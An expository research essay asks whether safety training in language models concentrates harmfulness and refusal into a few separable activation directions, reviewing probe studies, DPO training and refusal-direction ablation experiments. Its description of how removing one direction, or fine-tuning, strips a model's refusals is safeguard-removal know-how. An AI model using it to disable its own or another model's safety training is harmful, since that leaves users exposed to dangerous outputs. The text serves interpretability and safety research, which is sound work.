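# Does Safety Training Concentrate Harmfulness into a Few Separable Internal Directions?

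## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that offer such models as assistants first train them on an enormous amount of text, then train them further, partly so that they will decline requests for help with things such as weapons and fraud. This part of the training is called safety training. How well it withstands tampering matters in practice because anyone can download many of these models and edit their weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

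Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have looked for what produces the refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 openly available chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. In each model's internal space, they found one direction whose removal largely stopped the model from refusing.

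One direction is a very small part of a space with thousands of dimensions. A natural explanation is that safety training gathers everything the model represents about harm into one place, and that this is also why the training is so easy to undo. This explanation combines several claims that could be true or false separately. Safety training might use a direction that already existed. It might separate harmful from harmless requests along many directions, only one of which controls refusals. A model could even have a very clear internal signal for harm that has no effect on its answers.

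### Activations and the residual stream

The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. It typically has thousands of entries, so one can treat it as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a unit vector, an arrow of length 1. Multiplying the activation and the unit vector entry by entry and adding the products gives the projection, a single number that measures how far the point lies along the direction. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), each point lies at varying distances along thousands of directions at once, and a trained model uses many of these directions to represent features of the text that help with prediction.

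Each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it. Arditi and colleagues write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the activation of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, and describe a layer in two steps:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Attn, short for attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, transforms each token's list of numbers separately. The running total is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. Because each layer adds to this total, what an early layer writes along a direction stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. Ablating, or removing, a direction means multiplying it by the activation's projection onto it and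 subtracting the result from the activation. This makes the projection zero and leaves everything perpendicular to the direction unchanged.

### Concepts as directions

The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction goes back to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier, simpler language models assigned to words. King minus queen was close to man minus woman, so one direction roughly represented gender. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues popularised a general version called the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

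Lee and colleagues also found that people use the claim that features are directions loosely. The strong form, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is false because some language models place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak form, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute because a defender can always reply that the claim doesn't cover the counterexample. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name a model, a place inside it, a feature and a set of inputs.

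Whether a model seems to represent something linearly can depend on the labels researchers choose. In one example, researchers studied a small model trained on records of Othello games, using probes (simple classifiers that predict a property from the model's activations). Probes for black and white pieces were only 62 to 75 percent accurate, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 percent at the fourth of seven layers. Someone who had tried only the colours would have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly. Harmfulness is a much vaguer label than the colour of a piece, so the choice of label could matter at least as much there.

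The survey also distinguishes between a feature being decodable, meaning that a weighted sum recovers it from the activations, and the model using that feature. A probe can establish that a feature is decodable, but establishing that the model uses it requires changing the activation and seeing whether the output changes to match.

### How to find a direction

The commonest recipe is the difference in means. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations of each set at the same layer and token position, and subtract:

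$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t)$$

Arditi and colleagues took their harmful prompts from benchmark collections such as AdvBench and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The vector $r$ points from the harmless average to the harmful average, and its length is the distance between them. For example, in two dimensions instead of thousands, if harmless prompts average (1, 2) and harmful ones (4, 6), the difference is (3, 4), its length is 5 and its direction is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average scores 7.2 along that direction and the harmless average 2.2, so the gap in scores is also 5.

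A linear probe uses the same labelled activations to fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$, so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for harmful prompts and negative for harmless ones with as few mistakes as possible. If some choice of $w$ and $b$ makes no mistakes, the two classes are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary has all the harmful activations on one side and all the harmless ones on the other. Unlike the difference in means, a probe takes into account how much activations vary within each class. If the second coordinate in the example varied widely from prompt to prompt, a probe would put most of its weight on the first coordinate, while the difference in means would still point along (0.6, 0.8).

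The two vectors also differ in kind. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a difference in means is a displacement that can be added to an activation, whereas a probe's weights are used to compute a reading from one. If the second axis is stretched tenfold, the displacement (3, 4) becomes (3, 40), but the probe's second weight must be divided by ten to give the same readings. The two are easy to confuse because both are lists of numbers of the same length. Yao and colleagues see a similar problem in the refusal experiment, where one test adds $r$ at its full length, another removes its direction, for which length is irrelevant, and both results count as evidence for a single refusal direction. They accept both operations as valid but object that the assumptions change between them without anyone saying so.

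### The stages of training

Testing whether safety training creates or enlarges such a direction requires comparing a model before and after the training and knowing what the training involved. Few developers publish their full training recipe, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 models, which *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. A shorter midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens concentrates on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and its data deliberately include instructions with answers and worked reasoning. A further stage on long documents produces the base model, which has therefore already been trained on text in the form of instructions and replies. Training can include safety material this early too. *Similar Models Learn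 Differently* (2026) split a model into branches that differed only in the last window of pretraining, one of them a safety branch, and then trained every branch identically.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. For a harmful prompt, the example is normally a refusal or another safe reply. About 5 percent of the prompts in the SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for ordinary chat, come from safety collections (110,295 of 2,152,112). SFT for this version starts from a related model that had already gone through SFT on reasoning data, which included its own safety prompts, rather than from the base model.

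Preference training follows, on pairs of better and worse answers. A typical safety pair sets a refusal, as the better answer, against an unsafe completion. In the procedure of *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model itself samples three answers to each harmful prompt, and the prompt yields a pair only when it has produced both a refusal and an unsafe completion. Benign prompts go into the mix as well, which guards against a model that refuses everything. The usual method for learning from such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It minimises this loss:

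$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the better answer to a prompt, $y_l$ is the worse one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs. $p(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after that prompt, and $p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability from a frozen copy, usually the model as it was after SFT, so $g(y)$ measures how much likelier the answer has become. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is kept close to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the probability of the better answer, relative to the frozen copy, grows by a larger factor than that of the worse one. At the start the two models give the same probabilities, so both logarithms are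 zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the probability of the refusal and halving that of the unsafe completion lowers the loss to about 0.63. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, has more steps. People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Safety data at a reinforcement learning stage consist of harmful prompts and several sampled answers to each, eight in the experiments of the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Those experiments measure the refusal rate separately from safety, which is sensible because a model that refused everything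 would look perfectly safe. Olmo 3 has no safety category in its reinforcement learning data. Its safety training ends at the earlier DPO stage, where 26,671 of the 259,922 prompts are safety prompts.

The effect on behaviour is uneven. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion weights, at each stage on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0 percent of the time, the Instruct model 3.0 percent after SFT, and the final Instruct model 3.9 percent. DPO raised the rate, and reinforcement learning only partly reversed the increase. One possible reason for DPO's effect is that Olmo 3's developers built many of their pairs by taking the better answer from a large model and the worse one from a small model, so a pair did not necessarily contrast a refusal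 with an unsafe answer.

Not everything that changes between the base and final model comes from safety data. Latif and colleagues also tested versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, instruction following or general chat. These versions had no safety stage, and their unsafe rates ranged from 10.3 percent for instruction following to 55.7 percent for general chat. A difference in activations between a base model and an aligned one (a model after instruction and safety training) could also come from learning to follow instructions.

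No term in the DPO loss contains an activation. The loss depends on the probabilities of answers, and any internal change that produces the right probabilities will do, whether it sits along one direction or a thousand. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, spell out how a change in weights reaches the activations. If training changes a layer's weight matrix by $\Delta W$ and its constant term by $\Delta b$, then for an incoming activation $h$ the layer's output shifts by

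$$\Delta h = \Delta W\, h + \Delta b$$

The constant part shifts every prompt's activations by the same amount. Steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, does the same. A uniform shift cannot widen the gap between harmful and harmless prompts at that point in the model, so any widening there must come from $\Delta W\, h$, which depends on the input.

### The hypothesis as five premises

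The view that safety training concentrates harmfulness, and so weakens itself, amounts to a chain:

1. Harmful and harmless inputs are linearly separable in the model's activations.
2. Safety training causes this separation or widens it.
3. Few directions carry the separation.
4. The model's safe behaviour relies on those directions.
5. Safety is therefore easier to remove, and easier to reverse, than it would otherwise be.

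A hypothetical model shows how each step in the chain can fail. It receives four kinds of harmful requests, about weapons, fraud, drugs and stalking, and its harmless prompts all map to the origin of activation space.

A base model might already place harmful prompts at a distance of 4 from harmless ones, and the distance might still be 4 after safety training. In that case, pretraining made the classes separable, and safety training only attached a refusal to the existing signal. Real models may work this way. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, used a simplified mathematical model to show that next-token prediction and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, together promote linear representations of concepts. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports work in which linear probes could separate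 concepts related to trustworthiness early in pretraining. The effect of later training may also differ between concepts. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that the truthfulness direction was highly similar in both, while the refusal direction had changed.

Training could instead widen the gap from 1 to 4 along a separate axis for each kind of request. A weapons prompt would then be at (4, 0, 0, 0), a fraud prompt at (0, 4, 0, 0), and so on. With equal numbers of each kind, the difference in means is (1, 1, 1, 1), and its direction is (½, ½, ½, ½). Ablating that direction moves the weapons prompt to (3, −1, −1, −1), which leaves three quarters of its signal on the weapons axis. So training can widen the separation without concentrating it in a few directions. The difference in means gives exactly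 one direction however many the model uses, so it can't be used to count them.

The separation could instead be as concentrated as possible, with all four kinds on one axis when measured at the last token of the prompt. The later layers might still compute whether to refuse from the activations at the words of the request, without ever using that axis. In that case, ablating the axis would ruin a probe's accuracy but leave every refusal in place.

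Finally, suppose the refusals do depend on the axis, so that ablation stops them. Showing that concentration makes them easier to remove still requires a comparison with a second model that refuses just as reliably but uses many directions. If the same small amount of further training undoes the refusals of both models, concentration made no difference to that method of removal. Showing that the model can be reversed, so that it pursues harm, requires still more evidence. Ablation moves a harmful prompt to 0, where the harmless ones are, and the model simply answers it. Inversion pushes the prompt to the opposite side, at −4, where no ordinary prompt lands, and the geometry doesn't guarantee that the model will then pursue harm or even write sense. In the steering experiments of Xu and colleagues on two instruction-tuned models, the models' ability to give coherent, on-task answers generally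 peaked with little or no push and declined as the push grew in either direction.

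## Linear separability and what a probe can show

Many papers report that language models place different kinds of input in different parts of activation space. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, found that 11 models separate subjects this way, and do so more clearly under prompts that elicit reasoning or aligned behaviour. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, traced the difference between safe and unsafe concepts to one direction at one layer, and tested it in 16 languages besides English. These results bear on the hypothesis's first premise, that harmful and harmless inputs are linearly separable, but this premise is easy to satisfy and much weaker than it sounds.

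### What the definition leaves open

A set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $B$ of benign ones are linearly separable if some $w$ and $b$ make $w \cdot x + b$ positive for every activation $x$ from $H$ and negative for every one from $B$. Separability is a yes-or-no property that depends only loosely on the distance between the class averages. Two classes whose averages are 0.01 apart are separable if each is packed tightly enough, while two whose averages are 4 apart are not separable if even one activation from $H$ lies in the middle of those from $B$.

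Separability doesn't establish concentration either. The hypothetical model represents four kinds of harmful request on four axes, yet a single linear boundary separates them all from harmless prompts. With weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and an offset of −2, every harmful prompt scores 2 and every harmless one scores −2.

Linear separability also does not show that the model's behaviour depends on the boundary. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared chat models with refusal-ablated versions, whose edited weights no longer write the refusal direction. Harmful and harmless prompts were about equally easy to tell apart in both, with scores within 0.003 of each other on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

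In thousands of dimensions, separability is also cheap. On a sheet of paper, a straight line can split three points that aren't in a row into any two groups. With four points, straight lines can produce 14 of the 16 possible groupings. Thomas Cover published the general count in 1965. For $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, with no special alignment among them, the number of groupings that a flat boundary can produce is

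$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

When $n$ is at most $d+1$, this equals $2^n$, which is every possible grouping. When $n$ is $2(d+1)$, it equals half of them. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so the two thresholds are 4,097 and 8,194 prompts. Someone could label 450 prompts by tossing a coin and still expect to find a boundary that separates them without mistakes. That boundary would do no better than guessing on new prompts, so a probe's results count as evidence only when they come from prompts outside its training set.

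### Measuring the gap

Most studies report AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Suppose that the scores of each class follow a bell curve with variance 1, and that the two averages are a distance $\Delta$ apart. The difference between a harmful score and a harmless score then has average $\Delta$ and variance 2, and the chance that it is positive is

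$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, runs this formula backwards to turn measured AUROCs into distances. With averages 2 apart, AUROC is about 0.92. With averages 4 apart it is about 0.998, and any further widening has only 0.002 left in which to show up.

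The Fisher ratio has no such ceiling. It divides the squared gap between the averages by the sum of the two variances:

$$F = \frac{(\mu_H - \mu_B)^2}{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

In the example, the ratio rises from 2 to 8. Unlike the raw distance, it stays the same if every activation doubles in size, because its numerator and denominator both quadruple. This makes it useful for comparing a base model with an aligned one, since training can change the overall size of activations without making the classes easier to tell apart.

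The Bhattacharyya distance measures how little two distributions overlap. For two bell curves it is

$$D_B = \frac{(\mu_H - \mu_B)^2}{4(\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_B^2)} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_B^2}{2\,\sigma_H \sigma_B}$$

With equal variances, the second term is zero and the Bhattacharyya distance is a quarter of the Fisher ratio, so it rises from 0.5 to 2. With unequal variances, the second term is positive even if the averages are equal. Two classes with the same average and standard deviations of 1 and 3 have a distance of 0.26 but an AUROC of 0.5. A rise in the distance therefore doesn't prove that harmful prompts have moved away from harmless ones. The distance is harder to estimate for whole activations than for scores, because a few hundred prompts are too few to show how thousands of coordinates vary together.

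The true-positive rate at 1 percent false positives is the metric closest to how people use detectors. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector flags 1 percent of harmless prompts, then measures the share of harmful prompts it flags.

| Gap between averages | AUROC | True positives at 1% false positives | Fisher ratio | Bhattacharyya distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 2 | 0.5 |
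| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.99999 | 99.99% | 18 | 4.5 |

This rate depends on the tails of the two curves, which have little effect on AUROC. Llorente-Saguer used two methods to fit directions in 12 small models. Their mean AUROCs were 0.982 and 0.975, and their true-positive rates were 79.7 and 70.6 percent. ShieldGemma, a separate safety classifier with 9 billion weights, had an AUROC of 0.939 on the same prompts but caught only 30.4 percent of the harmful ones. Two bell curves of equal width with that AUROC would give about 44 percent. The rate is also noisy, because with 750 harmless test prompts, as in this study, the threshold depends on seven or eight of them.

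*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researcher, reports an AUROC of 1.000 between harmful requests and harmless ones with aggressive wording in all six models, whether base, chat or refusal-ablated. Those figures can't show whether alignment widened the gap, because the base models already had the maximum score.

Accuracy can also level off and hide differences between models. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probed 37 snapshots of a small Olmo 2 model, from the first 36,000 steps of its pretraining, for the difference between morally loaded and neutral sentences. Accuracy reached about 95 percent by step 4,000 and stayed there. The paper's alternative is to measure how much random noise must be added to the activations to push accuracy below 60 percent. After further training on three different collections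 of text, the probes' peak accuracies were 74, 75 and 75 percent, but the average noise required was 5.63 for one collection and 6.94 and 7.38 for the others. This measure must be corrected for scale, because activations in that model grow about eightfold from early to late layers and the same noise disturbs large activations less. A simpler remedy is to plot error on a logarithmic scale, as *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) does, so that a fall from 2 percent to 1 percent looks as large as one from 20 to 10.

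### What else differs between the datasets

None of these measures shows which feature of the prompts a score responds to. Harmful and harmless prompts usually come from different collections, written by different people for different purposes. In Llorente-Saguer's data, every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop, while only 0.1 percent of the Alpaca prompts ended in any punctuation. A classifier using only this difference reached an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before fitting any direction. Arditi and colleagues used the same two collections to find their refusal direction, but their main evidence is that removing the direction stops refusals, which a punctuation detector would not explain.

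The two collections also differ in vocabulary and register. One might consist of blunt commands and the other of questions or descriptions. Format alone can be enough for a probe to tell them apart. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model represents its input as a test. When benchmark questions were used as the examples of tests and casual messages as the examples of real use, probes could get close to 100 percent accuracy from the format. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* describes a similar failure with attacks on AI agents, where a banner of scrambled, meaningless text could score as high as a malicious one.

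*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much such differences inflate results. The benchmark combined 18 datasets of malicious and benign inputs. Many were entirely one or the other, so a classifier could often predict the label by recognising the dataset. A classifier identified the source dataset 89 percent of the time from raw activations, and 96.6 percent of the time after a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into more interpretable features) had processed them. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when each dataset was held out of training and used for testing. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

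### The case against probes

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes for malicious input learn surface patterns rather than harmfulness. They trained probes on the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt, using seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was at least 98.8 percent on new prompts from the same collections. On collections not used in training, it was 79.2 to 95.2 percent for the harmless prompts in Dolly, but only 0 to 30.5 percent for the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4 to 43.4 percent for those in AdvBench.

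A much cruder method, a naive Bayes classifier, did nearly as well on the familiar collections. It used only counts of words and short word sequences, not a language model's activations, and scored between 84 and 100 percent, mostly above 95.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content in the harmful prompts with innocent content of the same length and grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o also paraphrased these cleaned prompts to remove their instructional phrasing. A probe that tracks harm should call the original prompts malicious and the other two versions benign. The table gives accuracy against these labels, in percent, for probes trained on Alpaca and the harmful collection named.

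| Model | Harmful collection | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

Across all the collections tested, the probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of the cleaned, harmless prompts as malicious. Alarming words also caused false alarms. The probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of the safe prompts in XSTest, a prompt set for detecting exaggerated caution that includes safe questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

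The choice of layer hardly mattered. Even at the first layer, where the model has done little more than look up the words, accuracy on familiar collections was 94.2 to 97.9 percent. Post-training also made little difference. On unfamiliar AdvBench prompts, probe scores went from 33.1 percent on the base model to 34.2 percent on the tuned one for Gemma 3 4B, from 46.7 to 41.7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 45.7 to 43.4 percent for Qwen2.5 14B. Only Gemma's score rose, although the paper describes the tuned models as marginally better.

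These experiments show that high probe accuracy on standard collections is poor evidence of a harmfulness signal, but they don't show that the models lack one. When Wang and colleagues asked the models themselves to classify prompts from four collections, the answers were right 96.5 to 100 percent of the time. The probes had learned from data in which phrasing predicted the label almost perfectly, so training did not penalize them for relying on it. The paraphrasing experiment also left out harmful requests without the usual phrasing, which would have shown whether the probes miss harm in an unfamiliar form.

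The collapse on HarmBench and AdvBench is hard to interpret because those collections contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy is just the share of prompts that score above a threshold fixed during training. Suppose harmless prompts average 0 and harmful training prompts average 10, each with variance 1, and the threshold is 5. If the harmful prompts in a new collection average 4 with the same variance, the probe catches only 16 percent of them, yet its AUROC against the harmless prompts is still 0.998. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) draws the same distinction between AUROC, which depends on the order of the scores, and accuracy at a fixed threshold, which also depends on their values. We can't tell from the accuracies that Wang and colleagues report whether a probe has a misplaced threshold or no useful signal, or whether the question about the bomb scored higher than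 the question about the bread.

### How well controlled probes transfer

The best reply comes from probes trained on prompts with matched wording. Tsatsos used XSTest, whose 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts share alarming words, as in killing a Python process and killing a person. Each test used both safe and unsafe versions of a type of prompt left out of the probe's training data. The probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 in four base models, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. The activations evidently held information about harm that those text classifiers could not recover.

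The probes lost much of that advantage on OR-Bench, a benchmark of toxic prompts and benign ones that sound harmful. The four probes had AUROCs of 0.669, 0.702, 0.747 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, they flagged 59 to 81 percent of the toxic prompts and almost no ordinary instructions, but also 29 to 42 percent of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. The threshold problem also appeared on OR-Bench, where a threshold that caught 90 percent of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts.

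Other transfer results look stronger but control for less. After removing the punctuation, Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to AdvBench and Alpaca and tested them on collections not used in the fitting. Mean AUROC was 0.961 for HarmBench against Alpaca and 0.979 for HarmBench against the safe half of XSTest. For JailbreakBench, another harmful collection, the figures were 0.962 and 0.975. These results are evidence against the claim that probes always fail on new data. But the baselines did not include a word-count classifier, and harmful collections resemble one another in phrasing, so some of the transfer could still come from surface features of the text.

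David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, held whole datasets out of probe training across 13 benchmarks and added a short instruction after each prompt telling the model to classify it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction raised the probe's AUROC on HarmBench from 81 to 91 percent, and the average gain over nine datasets was nearly 4 points. Asking the model to sort inputs into "A" and "B", with no mention of malice, worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign". David and Fomin therefore do not claim that their probe detects true harmfulness.

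A good probe score is weaker evidence when a text baseline also scores well. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, a probe from a clean model had an AUROC of 0.824 to 0.942 on unseen prompts after a fine-tuning attack on the model, while a classifier using only words scored 0.813. The evidence as a whole favours a real signal beyond vocabulary, but a considerably weaker one than AUROCs of 0.98 or 0.99 suggest.

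### Controls for a before-and-after comparison

Comparing a base model with its aligned version removes some confounds, because both models receive the same prompts, with the same differences in punctuation and vocabulary. It doesn't remove all of them, since training could make a model more sensitive to phrasing, which would widen the separation a probe finds between harmful and harmless prompts.

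Matched prompts are the first safeguard against a probe that only detects particular words. Reblitz-Richardson built pairs such as lying to one's parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a younger brother, in which the verb stays the same and the moral difference depends on the combination of words. A word-count classifier still reached 63 percent accuracy on these pairs, which sets a baseline for the probe. The next check is to train the probe on three types of sentence and test it on a fourth that shares almost none of their contrasting words, to see whether it has learned more than a list of words. Held-out datasets extend that test to prompts written by other people.

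Comparisons between base and aligned models also need to use the same prompt format. Chat models normally receive each prompt inside a template that marks the user's turn, but base models have no such template. When Llorente-Saguer added the template to prompts for four tuned models, the true-positive rate at a 1 percent false-positive rate rose from 69.3 to 90.8 percent without any change to the weights. A study that used the template only for the aligned model could mistake this gain for an effect of safety training. Results also depend on where researchers read the activations, since two ways of reading the same layer gave directions about 73 degrees apart.

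Probing an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, shows how much separation comes from the input alone. Even a random network represents different words as different lists of numbers, so a probe could tell two vocabularies apart before the network has learned anything. Pretraining accounts only for the increase in separation from the untrained model to the base model, and safety training could account only for any further increase in the aligned model.

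The remaining control is a causal test, which compares how the model's answers change when its activations are shifted along the direction and when they are shifted equally far along a random direction. Probes alone can miss an important effect of tuning. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that, in 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models. The clearer difference after tuning was that the MLP layers wrote the refusal signal more strongly and more selectively.

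## Refusing a request and recognising that it is harmful

Arditi and colleagues started this debate with a causal experiment. They changed the activations of 13 chat models, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, and measured how often the models still refused. Their result is about refusal, and it may also be about harmfulness, depending on what the direction they found represents. Their experiment could not settle what it represents.

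### Removing and adding a direction

For each model, Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference in mean activations between the two sets, at every layer and for each chat-template token after the instruction. They tested these candidate directions on a separate set of prompts and kept the one that worked best as an intervention, regardless of how well it separated harmful from harmless prompts. Removing the direction had to stop refusals of harmful requests and leave answers to harmless ones almost unchanged, and adding it had to cause refusals of harmless requests.

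The two interventions are

$$\text{ablation: } h' = h - (h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r, \qquad\qquad \text{addition: } h' = h + r$$

where $h$ is an activation, $r$ is the difference in means at its full length, and $\hat r$ is the same vector scaled to length 1. Ablation applies at every layer and every token, so no layer can write the direction back for a later one to use. Addition applies at one layer only.

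In two dimensions, let $h = (3, 4)$ and $\hat r = (1, 0)$. The projection $h \cdot \hat r$ is 3, so ablation gives $(3, 4) - 3\,(1, 0) = (0, 4)$. Suppose that harmful prompts average (3, 4) and harmless ones average (−2, 4), which makes $r$ equal to (5, 0). Adding $r$ to a harmless prompt at (−2, 4) moves it to (3, 4), the harmful average. Ablation moves both averages to (0, 4), so the first coordinate no longer distinguishes them. Ablation leaves the second coordinate unchanged, so if harmful and harmless prompts also differed there, later layers could still tell them apart.

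The researchers tested ablation on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and scored the answers in two ways. The refusal score is the share of answers containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, labels as safe. Both are needed because a model can drop the apology and still write nothing harmful, or apologise and then comply. Both scores fell steeply across the 13 models. Adding the direction made the models tend to refuse 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list three health benefits of yoga. Ablation did little damage to most measures of general ability, but it consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

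*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) gives a common summary of the finding, that a single direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. "Necessary" here means that refusals mostly stop when the direction is removed, though other directions could also be necessary. "Sufficient" means that adding the direction produces refusals while the rest of the model works as usual, though other vectors could do the same. Both terms describe averages over particular prompts in particular models. They don't explain where the direction came from, which Arditi and colleagues discuss in an appendix on base models.

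Neither word establishes what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say they named it for its effect, and that it might represent something like harm or danger, or might have no simple interpretation.

### Telling the two signals apart

Their prompts could not settle the question because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. A signal for "this is harmful" and a signal for "decline this" would therefore have given the same difference in means. Separating the two signals requires harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

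Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected such prompts for several chat models. They read activations at two positions: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the full prompt, after the template tokens that close the user's turn. At both positions, the model has already processed the entire request. For each position, they located two reference clusters, harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered, and checked which cluster the misbehaving cases were closer to.

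| Request and response | Nearer cluster at the end of the instruction | Nearer cluster at the end of the full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while activations a few tokens later grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. They used the difference in mean activations at the first position as a harmfulness direction and the difference at the second as a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

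The low cosine is weaker evidence for two signals than it looks, because the two directions come from different tokens. Llorente-Saguer read the same layer in two ways and got directions 73 degrees apart, a cosine of about 0.29, for what was meant to be a single signal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows how much token position matters in GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. The harm direction at the instruction token had a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction further downstream, but 0.977 with a refusal direction taken at the same token, where the prompts used to build the two largely overlapped. The case for two signals therefore rests on how the prompts on which the model misbehaves cluster, and on the effects of moving the activations.

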